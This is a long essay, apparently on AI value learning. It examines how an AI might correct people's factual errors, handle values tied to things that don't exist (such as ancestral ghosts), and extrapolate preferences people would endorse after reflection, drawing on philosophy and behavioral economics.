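Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that a person's values can be sharply separated from her beliefs. Much work on learning values assumes that an AI can split a person into a utility function, a probability distribution and a description of her irrationality, then combine the utility function with better beliefs. In one of his examples, a woman wants to be free of depression and thinks of it as one hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. She adopted the idea of depression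 because it helped her explain and predict how she felt, and then came to want the depression itself gone. If the AI corrects her belief about what depression is, it also changes what she was wishing for. The psychologists' account doesn't determine whether she would now be satisfied with better sleep and more energy.

Demski suggests that an AI should use models that are good at tracking what a person cares about, as judged by her own beliefs. For example, she might think that an excellent psychiatrist can judge her depression better than she can, and defer to the psychiatrist without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. This would let the AI improve on her model without simply imposing its own. But which measure of depression is better depends partly on why she minds being depressed, so the AI would already need to know her values to correct her beliefs.

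Some words, such as "pure" and "natural", both describe a thing and evaluate it. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Suppose a man wants natural remedies and believes that natural substances are gentle. The AI tells him that deadly nightshade is natural. He might reply that some natural things are dangerous, and stop using the word as praise. Or he might say that a poison isn't what he meant by a natural remedy, and so keep the word as praise but change what it describes. Since the same fact could lead to either reply, a designer who predicts his reply has to guess whether he would give up the praise or the description, and the AI's later choices of remedy will depend on that guess.

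Errors about the person herself are harder still to correct. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress a friend and fit in. Her mistake is factual, but correcting it would also remove one of her values. The definition of the corrected model permits this, because nobody set out to change her values. A designer could leave Betty ignorant because her mistake concerns her values, but that would exempt some factual errors from correction.

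### Light bulbs before and after the facts

Economists have tried correcting shoppers' factual errors. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) studied why Americans kept buying incandescent bulbs when a compact fluorescent lamp (CFL) used a quarter of the electricity and saved about $5 a year. In 2010, only 28% of the household sockets that could take a CFL had one. Some people disliked CFLs, and others may not have known how much incandescent bulbs cost to run.

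The main experiment had 1,533 participants from a nationally representative online panel. They each received $10 and chose between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. Then they read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The experimenters picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so people had a reason to answer honestly. For the treatment group, one screen compared the cost of eight years of light:

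- $56 with incandescents, of which $48 was for electricity
- $16 with a CFL, of which $12 was for electricity

Participants heard a recording of the text and took a short quiz on the difference. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

Before receiving the information, people would pay an average of $2.90 more for the CFL than for the incandescents. The information raised that premium by an average of $2.30 compared with the control group. When the two packages cost the same, it increased the CFL's share of choices by about 12 percentage points, to 77%, and the other 23% still wanted incandescents. The effect was not significantly different for people in the treatment group who had also read that CFLs contain mercury and take longer to warm up.

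Allcott and Taubinsky inferred the size of people's mistakes from these changes. They assumed the information was a "pure nudge", which tells people the facts, makes them attend fully to those facts, and has no other effect. Under that assumption, if a person would pay $2 more for a CFL after reading the screen, she had been undervaluing it by $2.

They then worked out what the mistakes implied for policy. A $1 subsidy would persuade people whose preference for incandescents was worth about 50 cents on average. The information had raised the value these people placed on a CFL by $2.11, so each would gain about $1.61 by switching. As the subsidy grows, it reaches people with stronger reasons for their choice, and in this calculation the best subsidy was about $3.

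A ban on incandescents would also force the change on the 4.3% who had refused the CFL at every price offered. The calculation values their preference for incandescents at $15, the typical figure given by people whom no listed price would persuade to switch. Information offset less than $2 of that, so a ban would cost each of them about $13. Overall, the ban would produce a net loss of 44 cents per package sold. The size of that loss depends heavily on the $15 figure, but there was still a loss when the calculation used $12 or $20 instead.

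This experiment comes close to a practical test for the corrected model. The participants updated their own beliefs, so nobody had to recover their priors or separate their beliefs from their values by calculation. The experiment also shows why a designer shouldn't assume that everyone who makes an apparently costly choice is mistaken, since some participants already knew the cost, or learned it, and still preferred the old bulbs.

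The correction was incomplete, however. Although 89% of the treatment group eventually passed the quiz, only about 30% gave a correct figure for the savings in a later survey. The information had raised the value those people placed on the CFL by about a third more than it did for the group as a whole. Allcott and Taubinsky call the pure-nudge assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. A screen showing large savings may also make a person feel wasteful, and its designer chooses which facts to include. In one alternative scenario, where many people had a further bias that the information didn't remove, a ban was estimated to be beneficial.

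In a second experiment, research assistants surveyed 1,087 shoppers in four large home improvement stores and used a tablet to show half of them the running costs for the bulbs they planned to buy. Among shoppers who then bought bulbs of the relevant kind, the information raised the CFL's share by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points, while a discount worth an extra 20% raised it by about 10 points. Shoppers may already have learned about energy costs from displays in the aisle, leaving little to correct, or the store may have been too distracting for them to absorb the information. If the displays had worked, an AI should accept what shoppers chose, but if the shoppers were distracted, their choices still contained the error.

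### The rational agent inside the person

Allcott and Taubinsky's work belongs to behavioral welfare economics, which studies what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent or mistaken. A common approach, known as preference purification, is to work out what a person would have chosen if her reasoning had been sound. Correcting her factual errors is one part of this. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, for example, propose inferring someone's beliefs from his bets, assuming that he prefers more money to less, and then calculating what he would have chosen with correct beliefs. This is much like overwriting Ruth's rule for salad.

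*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that the approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Removing the shell is supposed to reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But economists haven't explained how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences should be consistent.

Their argument uses the example of Joe, a cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They imagine a second customer, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and every piece of published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to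 whichever is at the front, he makes no error in taking it. So even with perfect information, his choices might still depend on the display, and in that case Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to discover.

Infante and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who owned the mug and were deciding whether to sell it gave a median value of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money gave $3.12. Neither group had a false belief about the mug, so correcting factual errors can't show which price was right.

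Purification can even correct errors that nobody made. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. One method of purification assumes that people distort the probabilities, and replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones. But Infante and colleagues point out that people in studies of these choices have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. An AI that assumes people maximize expected utility could make the same mistake with Ruth, and correct a belief about salad that she never held.

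The objection is weaker when the AI corrects only plain factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less, and that those who choose a more expensive tariff have made a mistake. Alfred's error is of this kind, because what he wants is clear and his opinion doesn't affect whether Doggo is conscious. The light bulbs are an intermediate case, because their running costs are a matter of fact but the quality of their light is a matter of taste.

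The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a version of purification, replied to the critique in *On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016). He separates and questions three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by clarifying which view they criticize and acknowledging that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it. His division is useful for judging the light bulb study. The study's before-and-after choices bear on the second complaint because they are evidence about what informed people want, but they don't show that a government or an AI should act on the result.

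The best answer to the charge about an inner agent is a method from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that uses only people's choices. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the economist collects the choices a person makes in different circumstances and discards those made when something impaired her ability to attend to information or process it. The economist then ranks one option above another if the remaining choices consistently favor it, and leaves the two unranked if the choices conflict. Allcott and Taubinsky apply this idea to the bulbs by counting only the informed choices where informed and uninformed ones differ. The informed buyers are ordinary people who have read a screen about electricity, so the method doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside them.

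This answer leaves gaps in the ranking. The two values for the mug still conflict, and so do Joe's choices in the cafeteria. Someone also has to decide which circumstances count as an impairment, and a designer who disapproved of cake might be too ready to say that Joe was impaired when he chose it. For cases where an AI has to act despite a gap, Infante and colleagues offer a modest way to think about the decision, which they call regularization. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to tidy up inconsistent answers from an old questionnaire to reach a decision, and can do so without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences.

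Suppose Ruth's AI tells her the calories in everything on the menu. Over the next month, on evenings when she wants something light, she never orders the salad. She orders either soup or grilled fish, whichever is listed first. The AI has good reason to rule out the salad, but no reason to rank soup above fish. If it orders the soup because the restaurant that serves it is closer, it shouldn't record the choice as Ruth's preference.

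## When something the person values does not exist

Ruth and Edith were both wrong about the facts, but their words still referred to something. The salad has calories, and the well water either contains additives or doesn't. Edith's neighbor blames illness on the spirit of the well, and that variable in his model refers to nothing real. If he only wants to stay healthy, the AI can deal with the germs and ignore the spirit. But if he also wants the spirit to be calm for its own sake, correcting his model removes something he values.

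Wentworth's example of this problem was a person who wants ghosts to be happy. It confused some readers because, if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy, and the example seems to pose no problem for the AI. In a later essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, Demski accepts this point and changes the example until it does pose one.

### From a belief in ghosts to a morality based on them

Suppose Nora believes in ghosts and hopes they are happy, but also cares about many things unrelated to them. An AI that knows there are no ghosts can ignore this hope and serve her other values.

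Suppose that Nora and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. She explains why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives by appealing to what the ghosts want, so nearly every value she would describe mentions something that doesn't exist. Demski argues that even this is no great problem if her beliefs include how she would adjust if there were no ghosts. Write $U(x, g)$ for the value she gives to a state $x$ of the rest of the world when the ghosts' mood is $g$, which can be "happy", "angry" or, if there are no ghosts, "none". The AI only needs $U(x, \text{none})$, which it may be able to infer from how she talks about cousins who stopped believing and stayed honest.

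In Demski's last version, Nora wouldn't know what to do with herself if she learned the truth. She would eventually settle on some way to live, but as she is now, she doesn't trust that it would be a good one. Demski describes three ways she might react:

- She stops explaining her values in terms of ghosts but keeps the values, so she still thinks lying is wrong.
- She gives up every value that she explained in terms of ghosts, which leaves physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but not much concern for truth or family.
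- She tries to work out which values she would have come to hold anyway, and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

Suppose the AI is 90% sure that Nora would give up on truth and family. The forecast may be accurate, and the AI could use it to fill in $U(x, \text{none})$. But Nora would now regard that reaction as a breakdown and wouldn't want an AI to treat it as her considered view. She needs help with the philosophy before she has a considered view for the AI to predict.

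One reader of Demski's essay objects that he treats precise knowledge of someone's values as normal and Nora's self-doubt as a special case. The reader thinks people's values are always somewhat vague, and that people always have opinions about how others should interpret those values. This seems right, and it means that Nora's situations differ in degree. An AI can use a rough forecast of her reaction if she would accept most of the plausible reactions and little depends on which one she has.

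### Depression as a set of symptoms

Correcting someone's belief that depression is a single hidden condition also removes a variable she cares about. A single variable is a convenient way to summarize symptoms that occur together. If five symptoms all influence one another, a model that links each pair needs ten connections, while a model with one hidden cause needs only five. But a person who treats that variable as a further fact about the world could sleep well, have plenty of energy and enjoy her life, yet wonder whether she still had depression. If depression is only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, there is no further condition she could still have.

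Demski imagines an AI that understands all the symptoms of depression but has no variable for depression itself. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that their depression is gone, or use their simpler model of the world instead of its own.

Losing the variable is much less of a problem here than in Nora's case, where there are no ghosts and so no suffering for the AI to relieve. The woman who wants to be free of depression still can't sleep and is still miserable, whatever the best theory of her condition turns out to be. The AI has to decide how much each part of the condition matters to her, but it has no reason to doubt that some parts do.

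### Treating the value as void

The AI could delete the value. This is reasonable if Nora cared about the ghosts only for their own sake, as she might care about strangers in a distant country, and if none of her other values depended on them. Deletion would be absurd in the case of depression, where the AI would stop helping a miserable woman because psychologists had revised their account of her misery.

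Deletion is also harder to carry out than it sounds. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that ghosts exist. A lavish ceremony would be worth 10 points to Nora if they do, and it costs 1 point in other things she values. The ceremony's expected value is

$$0.001 \times 10 - 1 = -0.99,$$

so the AI doesn't hold it. But if everything Nora values depends on the ghosts, then in a world without them the ceremony costs her nothing. Its expected value becomes $0.001 \times (10 - 1) = 0.009$, and the AI holds the ceremony. It would do the same if the chance of ghosts were one in a billion.

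*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the same failure in an agent built to make diamonds. The agent's goal refers to diamonds made of carbon atoms that have no parts. When experiments show that atoms do have parts, the agent ignores ordinary diamonds and acts on the remote possibility that a giant computer outside its universe, containing indivisible atoms, is simulating the physics it observes. To make an AI drop a value whose object doesn't exist, the designer has to specify how much the person's other values are worth in that case.

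### Finding the nearest real thing

A second option is to look for something real that could take the place of the missing thing. The philosopher David Lewis developed an account of when a word can be passed on like this. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he takes everything a theory claims about a new entity and replaces the entity's name with a variable. If $T[x]$ is the result, the theory is committed to

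$$\exists x\; T[x],$$

which means that something or other fits the description. If exactly one thing fits, the name refers to it. If nothing comes close, the name refers to nothing, as with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Lewis allows that if one thing nearly fits, the name might refer to that instead. The theory that really gives the word its meaning would then be a slightly weaker one, which the near fit satisfies completely.

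Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, calls such near fits "imperfect deservers of the name". He accepts that we may have to give up some everyday opinions about colors, but if a property vanished whenever the lights went out, he doubts whether we should call it a color.

This account works well for depression. The woman believes that one condition disturbs her sleep, drains her energy and spoils her mood, and that treatment can relieve it. If we drop her belief in a single cause, nearly all her other beliefs are true of the set of symptoms, so she can still want to be rid of "depression".

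But there may be more than one near fit. The word could refer to all the symptoms together, or to the links between them that keep the condition going. In 1970 Lewis held that a term refers to nothing if several things satisfy its theory. Under the same rule for near fits, the woman's wish would be void because too many things nearly fit the word. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, a blog post, calls the 1970 view much worse than Lewis realized and reports that he later dropped it.

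An AI would still have to choose between the candidates if they required different treatments, and that choice depends partly on values. Arbital's article compares it to asking whether chimpanzees are people. Once we see a mind as a collection of abilities, we have to decide how much to care about a creature with only some of them. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a patient is cured if she is cheerful but still can't concentrate.

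The ghosts have no such obvious replacement. Nora believes that her ancestors still exist, know what the family is doing, and feel pleased or hurt. The wishes her grandmother expressed while alive come from the right person and support honesty, but wishes can't feel pleased when Nora burns incense. Whether they are close enough to count as the ghosts depends on which of Nora's beliefs define "ghost" for her. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that nothing settles which assumptions belong to the definition of a theoretical term. This is usually harmless because the term refers to the same thing whichever assumptions are included. Sometimes it leaves the reference undetermined, and then people have to refine the term. For Nora, refining "ghost" would mean deciding what she had loved about the ghosts.

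In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this idea to values. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat consists of the random motion of particles. They could despair because warmth "isn't real", or keep valuing it and accept that warmth was always this motion. He recommends the second response as the default, but admits that consistency alone is no reason to prefer it, since someone who had entirely stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent and wouldn't want to start again.

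When something a person values turns out not to exist, Yudkowsky sometimes recommends going back to the feeling that came before the theory and asking what in the real world it fits, instead of choosing the nearest substitute. For example, if people had decided that warmth was good because it contained a special fluid called caloric, he thinks they shouldn't transfer their affection to electricity just because it is the thing most similar to caloric. He suggests the same approach for someone who equated goodness with God's wishes and then stopped believing in God.

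For Nora, this means asking whether she loved her grandmother first and later came to think of her as a ghost. If so, the AI can help her look after her grandmother's memory and the relatives who are still alive. But if she came to care about her relatives through her belief in ghosts, going back could remove that care as well. Yudkowsky argues against going back so far, because belief in God-given, equal souls helped produce opposition to slavery, and few people would want to lose that opposition along with the belief.

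He also considers aliens who are born with a deep trust in an all-knowing Hive Queen. They can't go back to a time before that trust, so when they find that she doesn't know everything, they might obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build a better one. An AI could do something similar for Nora by training a chatbot on her grandmother's letters and making it easy to please. The chatbot would answer her and thank her for the incense, so it might match her description of a ghost better than a memory does, but she might still be horrified by it.

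Choosing a substitute means assuming the person cared about the features it shares with the original. Yudkowsky's article links to a question about whether to bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. Lemonade is a good guess if they wanted a cold drink, but not if they needed the juice for a recipe.

### Keeping the practices

The AI could also leave the ghosts out and preserve what Nora did because of them, such as telling the truth, working hard and visiting her parents. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and finds another reason to do so, such as a moral theory of the common good.

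Wei Dai offers some support for this approach in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. He points out that people follow rules and act out roles as well as pursue goals, so a designer who looks only for goals could miss some of their values. Nora may be honest partly because she sees herself as a dutiful granddaughter, and she can keep that role without believing that her grandmother is watching. One reader suggests a way to carry such values into a new model. The AI would look for a simple new rule that recommends nearly the same actions as the person's old way of deciding across a range of situations, giving more weight to the important ones.

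This assumes that the belief explained the practices but was not the only good reason for them, and sometimes it was the only reason. Pärnpuu imagines someone in the Middle Ages who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to eradicate them. Nobody should want to preserve that practice. He finds it hard to see what would justify the machine in replacing witches with bacteria as its target, since the two categories have no natural connection. But if the builder wanted less disease, the replacement is easy to justify, and it is the same kind of correction as killing the germs in the neighbor's well.

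For the woman with depression, the practices might include seeing a therapist, getting up at a regular time and taking medication. The AI should keep the ones that help. If she had been waiting for a single cure because she believed her depression had a single cause, the AI should tell her that several smaller treatments might work better.

### Asking, or declining to act

If the AI isn't sure why the person cared, it can ask. The woman with depression can probably say whether she would rather sleep better or feel less hopeless, because she knows both from experience. Nora can answer too if she merely hopes that the ghosts are happy. But if her whole morality depends on them and she doesn't trust her own reaction, she would have to use the judgment she distrusts to answer "What would you want if there were no ghosts?" The question may also make her doubt a belief she has built her life around.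 The AI can rely on a person's answer only if she can give reasons she would stand by, and Nora may need to reflect for a long time before she can.

Arbital's article on diamonds notes another obstacle. An AI that plans to consult its programmers needs to find them in its own model. If it defines a programmer in terms of atoms with no parts, it may lose track of the programmers when it loses track of the diamonds.

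The last option is to decline to act on the value. Demski would like an AI to "gracefully fail" when a person's concept has no good translation, instead of using the least bad one. Wei Dai describes a utility function that returns "I don't know" for some states of the world, but he leaves open how to calculate with that output. If Nora's value for a world without ghosts is unknown, and the AI is almost certain that it is in such a world, then the expected value of every action is unknown.

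If the part of her values that concerns the ghosts can be separated from the rest, the AI can avoid this by acting only on the rest. Unlike an AI that treats the value as void, it would also keep her options open, for instance by refusing to sell the family shrine even for a good price. This assumes that she may have had a reason for caring that still matters, although nobody knows yet what it was. Waiting does little harm when the question is what to do with a shrine, but much more when a depressed woman goes untreated while the AI tries to decide what her word means.

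### Values that don't depend on the ghosts

All of these responses would matter less if few of Nora's values depended on ghosts. A reader of Demski's essay uses shard theory to argue that this is likely. According to shard theory, a person's values are many separate influences on her decisions, called shards, each of which pushes for or against certain actions in certain situations. If Nora learns that there are no ghosts, the few shards that use the ghost variable may stop affecting her decisions, but the one that makes her protect her brother keeps working. The reader grants that one could invent a mind in which most values depended on a variable that learning would remove, but doesn't find the possibility very worrying.

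Pärnpuu makes a similar point about his dislike of stealing. He lists having been a victim of theft, disliking dishonesty and fearing punishment as reasons, and expects that he would still oppose stealing if he lost one of them.

Losing her belief in the ghosts can still change what Nora does when a decision is close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that affection pushes her toward honesty with a strength of 4, habit with 2 and her belief in the ghosts with 3. She resists a temptation of strength 5 whether or not she believes in them, but she resists a temptation of 7 only if she does. An AI that had only seen her face weak temptations might conclude that the belief made no difference to her honesty.

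Shard theory helps most with the Nora who explains her morality in terms of ghosts but would adjust predictably. Her explanations may have little to do with what moves her, because people often give reasons for habits they formed in other ways. However, the reply predicts which influences would survive, and the Nora who distrusts herself could fully accept that prediction and still doubt whether she should live by them. The reader's argument also depends on how people's values are actually arranged, and the comment gives no evidence about communities in which a shared belief supports most of morality.

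Another reader thinks the original example was already hard enough, even if all Nora does is light incense. She might do it for the ghosts' sake, because everyone in her community does it, or because she likes incense. The reader argues that since there are no ghosts, there must be other explanations for what she does, and some of them may be values that an AI could serve. This doesn't follow, because a false belief can explain an action by itself, as it does for Carlsmith's petrol drinker, who has no hidden taste for petrol.

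Still, people often have several motives for the same ritual, and the AI can look for them. If Nora lights the incense only when her neighbors visit, conformity probably matters. If she buys the expensive kind and burns it while she reads, she likes the smell. In either case the AI can keep her supplied with incense without taking a position on whether ghosts exist. But if she lights it alone, dislikes the smell, and does it only so that her grandmother won't feel forgotten, neither reader's argument settles whether the AI should let that wish lapse or help her direct it toward someone living.

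## Using the model the person would endorse after reflection

Nora can't yet say what she would value in a world without ghosts, because she doesn't trust how she would react to the news. After some years of thinking, reading and talking to people who once shared her belief, she might have an answer she could stand by. An AI that could forecast that answer could act on it now. The AI would then be aiming at her reflectively endorsed model, in which her concepts and values may change along with her beliefs.

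This target also covers people who have no factual mistake for an AI to correct. Carlsmith describes several in *On the limits of idealized values*. Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap her ticket. Giovanni thinks that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, but that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith supposes that each would want to change something on reflection.

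### Two proposals

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a better-informed version of that person would want them to want. This ideal advisor has full and vivid knowledge of the person's psychology and circumstances, and reasons without error. The advice is for the person as they are, so their actual character and situation stay fixed. For example, if Ruth's advisor knows everything about nutrition, the advisor has no use for a course on it but may well want Ruth to take one. The authority stays with Ruth because the advisor is an improved version of her, not a doctor or a philosopher.

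*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a more ambitious proposal for AI. It begins with someone who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense they want box B. The paper extends this idea from one mistaken guess to a person's whole outlook. The AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The fixed starting point is people as they are now, including their wishes about how the extrapolation should go. The AI should act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

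Yudkowsky also names three signs that an extrapolation is a poor guide. "Spread" means the AI can't predict where the person would end up, "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" means the present person would find the result hard to understand. Nora's case could have all three. The AI might be unable to tell whether she would become stricter or more relaxed, she might want both to honor her grandmother and to be free of her, and she might arrive at a view that would horrify her today.

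### Whether one person could compare the lives

Railton's advisor needs to know vividly what each option would be like. David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could have all of this knowledge. Part of what it is like to live as an Amish farmer is not knowing other ways of life firsthand, so an advisor who has already spent ten years in Manhattan can't have that experience. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, they will have many conflicting memories, and there is little reason to expect sound judgment from them.

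Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) focuses on the standpoint from which the advisor compares lives. How a life feels depends on the traits of the person living it, so an advisor may need a monk's temperament to appreciate a monk's life and a trader's to appreciate a trader's. But the advisor must have some temperament when finally comparing the two, and it will affect the verdict.

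A designer can reply that an AI only needs to know whether Ruth would rather have her father thinner or happier at dinner, not how she would rank every life she could lead. She could have the relevant experiences, such as eating with him more often or looking after a relative with heart disease. This reply works for narrow questions but is less help to Nora, who has to decide how to live.

Another possible reply is that Sobel and Rosati describe the limits of human memory and imagination, which a larger mind might overcome. But giving the advisor such a mind makes it stranger. Sobel also worried that a greatly improved advisor might see an ordinary human life the way we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

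Carlsmith illustrates how strange an idealized self's values could seem with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that it's "kind of like happiness", compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

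By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But this only shows what the process would do to him, and he still has to decide whether to trust it. Carlsmith also imagines expanding the mind of a dog called Fido until it understood everything. Few owners would consult that being about whether to have Fido put down. If that being has no special authority over Fido, a designer needs a reason to think people are different.

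### Why a better-informed version should have any authority

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies idealization. We have good reason to trust what someone with a working watch and good eyesight says about the time, because those conditions help people get the time right. A theory on which value is whatever an idealized advisor would want can't justify idealization this way, since it leaves nothing independent for the advisor to get right. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealize mainly to avoid embarrassing results about people who want terrible or pointless things.

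One reply is that people already defer to their better-informed selves when they ask, "What would I think if I understood this better?" Enoch answered that this habit makes most sense if people assume there is a truth about value to discover. Sobel gave a better reply in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), arguing that a desire is for a particular thing, and information shows the person what that thing is. Alfred's wish to make his puppy happy doesn't really favor a trip to the park with a robot he mistakes for a puppy, even if no independent truth about value exists.

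Sobel's reply justifies giving people information, but it does much less to justify making them calmer, kinder or more consistent, because those changes don't add to what they know about their options.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader suggested using idealization as a temporary theory until people understand what morality is. Carlsmith had once thought much the same. He reasoned that following our idealized attitudes is correct if value depends on them, and that reflection is still our only method for finding value if it doesn't. He has since become less confident in this argument because it relies on there being a well-defined procedure to follow. His essay considers three ways to define one.

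### Choosing a procedure without consulting the person

The designer could choose a procedure that is best for everyone, regardless of what the person thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate. Someone with full information knows all the facts about the world, and if no truths about value exist independently of us, what to value is then up to them.

But full information isn't enough. If what Ruth knows now can't tell her how much her father's weight matters compared with his enjoyment, it is hard to see why more facts would. So the designer also has to say how she should resolve the conflict. One popular method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Giovanni can do this by giving up the suit or by deciding that distance matters morally. He will tend to give up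 the suit if the procedure rewards simple principles, and to decide that distance matters if it protects strong intuitions.

Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories by pointing to the simple theories that turned out to be true. Carlsmith considers whether people could use the same standard in ethics, but doubts that it applies to a subject with no independent truth to check the results against. The same difficulty affects proposals to run many copies of a person who argue, trade and vote with one another, because different voting rules give different winners and the facts don't determine which rule to use.

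Adding traits to the advisor is no more neutral. Denny would change his mind if he pictured the lives at stake, so a designer who includes vivid imagination in the procedure has chosen the malaria charity over the piano. Carlsmith asks why the person should reflect when calm rather than when emotional. Most people would prefer to reflect when calm, but a designer who requires it is making a value judgment on their behalf.

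The procedure also has to exclude brainwashing, but it is hard to do so in neutral terms. One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message was. If an orator or a pattern of pixels could convince Ruth of anything, she has reason to distrust both. But people become attached to their home town in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test also misses suspicious influences that do depend on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her has to decide whether reading it counts as reflection, and knowing exactly what she would think afterwards doesn't help her decide.

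Finally, some people don't want full information. They might prefer to keep a few comforting false beliefs and not inquire further. A designer who insists on giving them every fact overrules one of the wishes the procedure was supposed to respect.

### Letting the person choose the procedure now

The designer could avoid imposing a procedure by using the one the person already favors. The reason for having Ruth reflect for a year in a cool frame of mind would then be that she trusts her cool judgments. Yudkowsky's phrase "the people we wished we were" relies partly on such preferences.

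Ruth may not have a settled view of how to reflect. Perhaps she would choose a year of reading on one day and long talks with her father on another, depending on something as trivial as the weather. Asking her to choose in the best way doesn't help, because she would still have to decide which way of choosing is best. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule.

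This approach also gives some of a person's attitudes power over the others. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, and she also wants to be rid of that desire. Most of us hope the second desire prevails, but the fact that it is about the first doesn't explain why it should. Similarly, a person who likes consistency may have to give up several things she cares about to achieve it, even though consistency may be just one of the things she values.

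The most serious problem with letting Nora choose how she reflects is that it treats her present opinions about procedure as infallible. Suppose she would accept only conclusions she reached by consulting the elders of her community, and wouldn't read anything by people who had stopped believing in ghosts. After reflecting this way, she would probably still believe the ghosts are real. A designer who treats her choice of procedure as final has no grounds for objecting, even though that choice rests on her belief in ghosts.

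People don't usually treat their own methods this way. If Ruth learned that her favorite way of reflecting would leave her indifferent to her father, she might well conclude that something was wrong with it. She would be using her values to judge the procedure as well as the reverse. Telling Nora that she wouldn't choose her procedure if she knew more appeals to a version of Nora who has already been through some other procedure.

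### Letting the idealized person choose

The remaining approach defines the right idealization procedure as the one the person would choose after being idealized. As it stands, this is circular, because the designer already needs a procedure to produce the idealized person who would make that choice.

The designer could require only that the person who comes out of a procedure would choose it again. Nearly any procedure can pass this test, because people will probably approve of whatever procedure gave them their values. Suppose someone brainwashes Ruth into wanting as many paperclips as possible. She is then glad it happened, since she thinks she would otherwise have wasted her life on other things. Similarly, the readers of the egoist novel recommend the novel.

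Adding checks to the reflection process doesn't help, because the last layer of checkers always goes unchecked. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving every step after a thousand years of their own thought. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of approval.

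In a comment on the essay, Christiano offers a more practical version, in which the person changes in small steps and decides on each step after taking the one before. Ruth might first learn how many calories are in the salad. Knowing that, she decides whether to spend a month reading about nutrition. If she does the reading, she then decides whom to talk to. She never has to trust a being she can't understand, because the next decision is always made by a version of her who is only slightly better informed. Christiano expects this to fix the most obvious and urgent problems, such as having to think under threat, but to leave hard questions about which further steps are best. He grants that even the early steps involve values, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting wishes.

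Small steps can still add up to a large change. If, for illustration, each step has an independent 99% chance of being one the original Ruth would accept, the probability that she would accept all of the first 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The method is safer with five steps, where the probability is about 95%, and five may be enough to decide what to order for dinner.

### Whether different routes lead to the same place

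These problems would matter less if every reasonable procedure produced the same answer. They might not, partly because the order of a person's experiences can affect their values. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, a man meets Suzy, a crypto enthusiast who likes Stoic philosophy. He follows her to Delaware for her medical training, and soon he is reading Seneca and has libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have ended up with different values, even if he read Seneca later.

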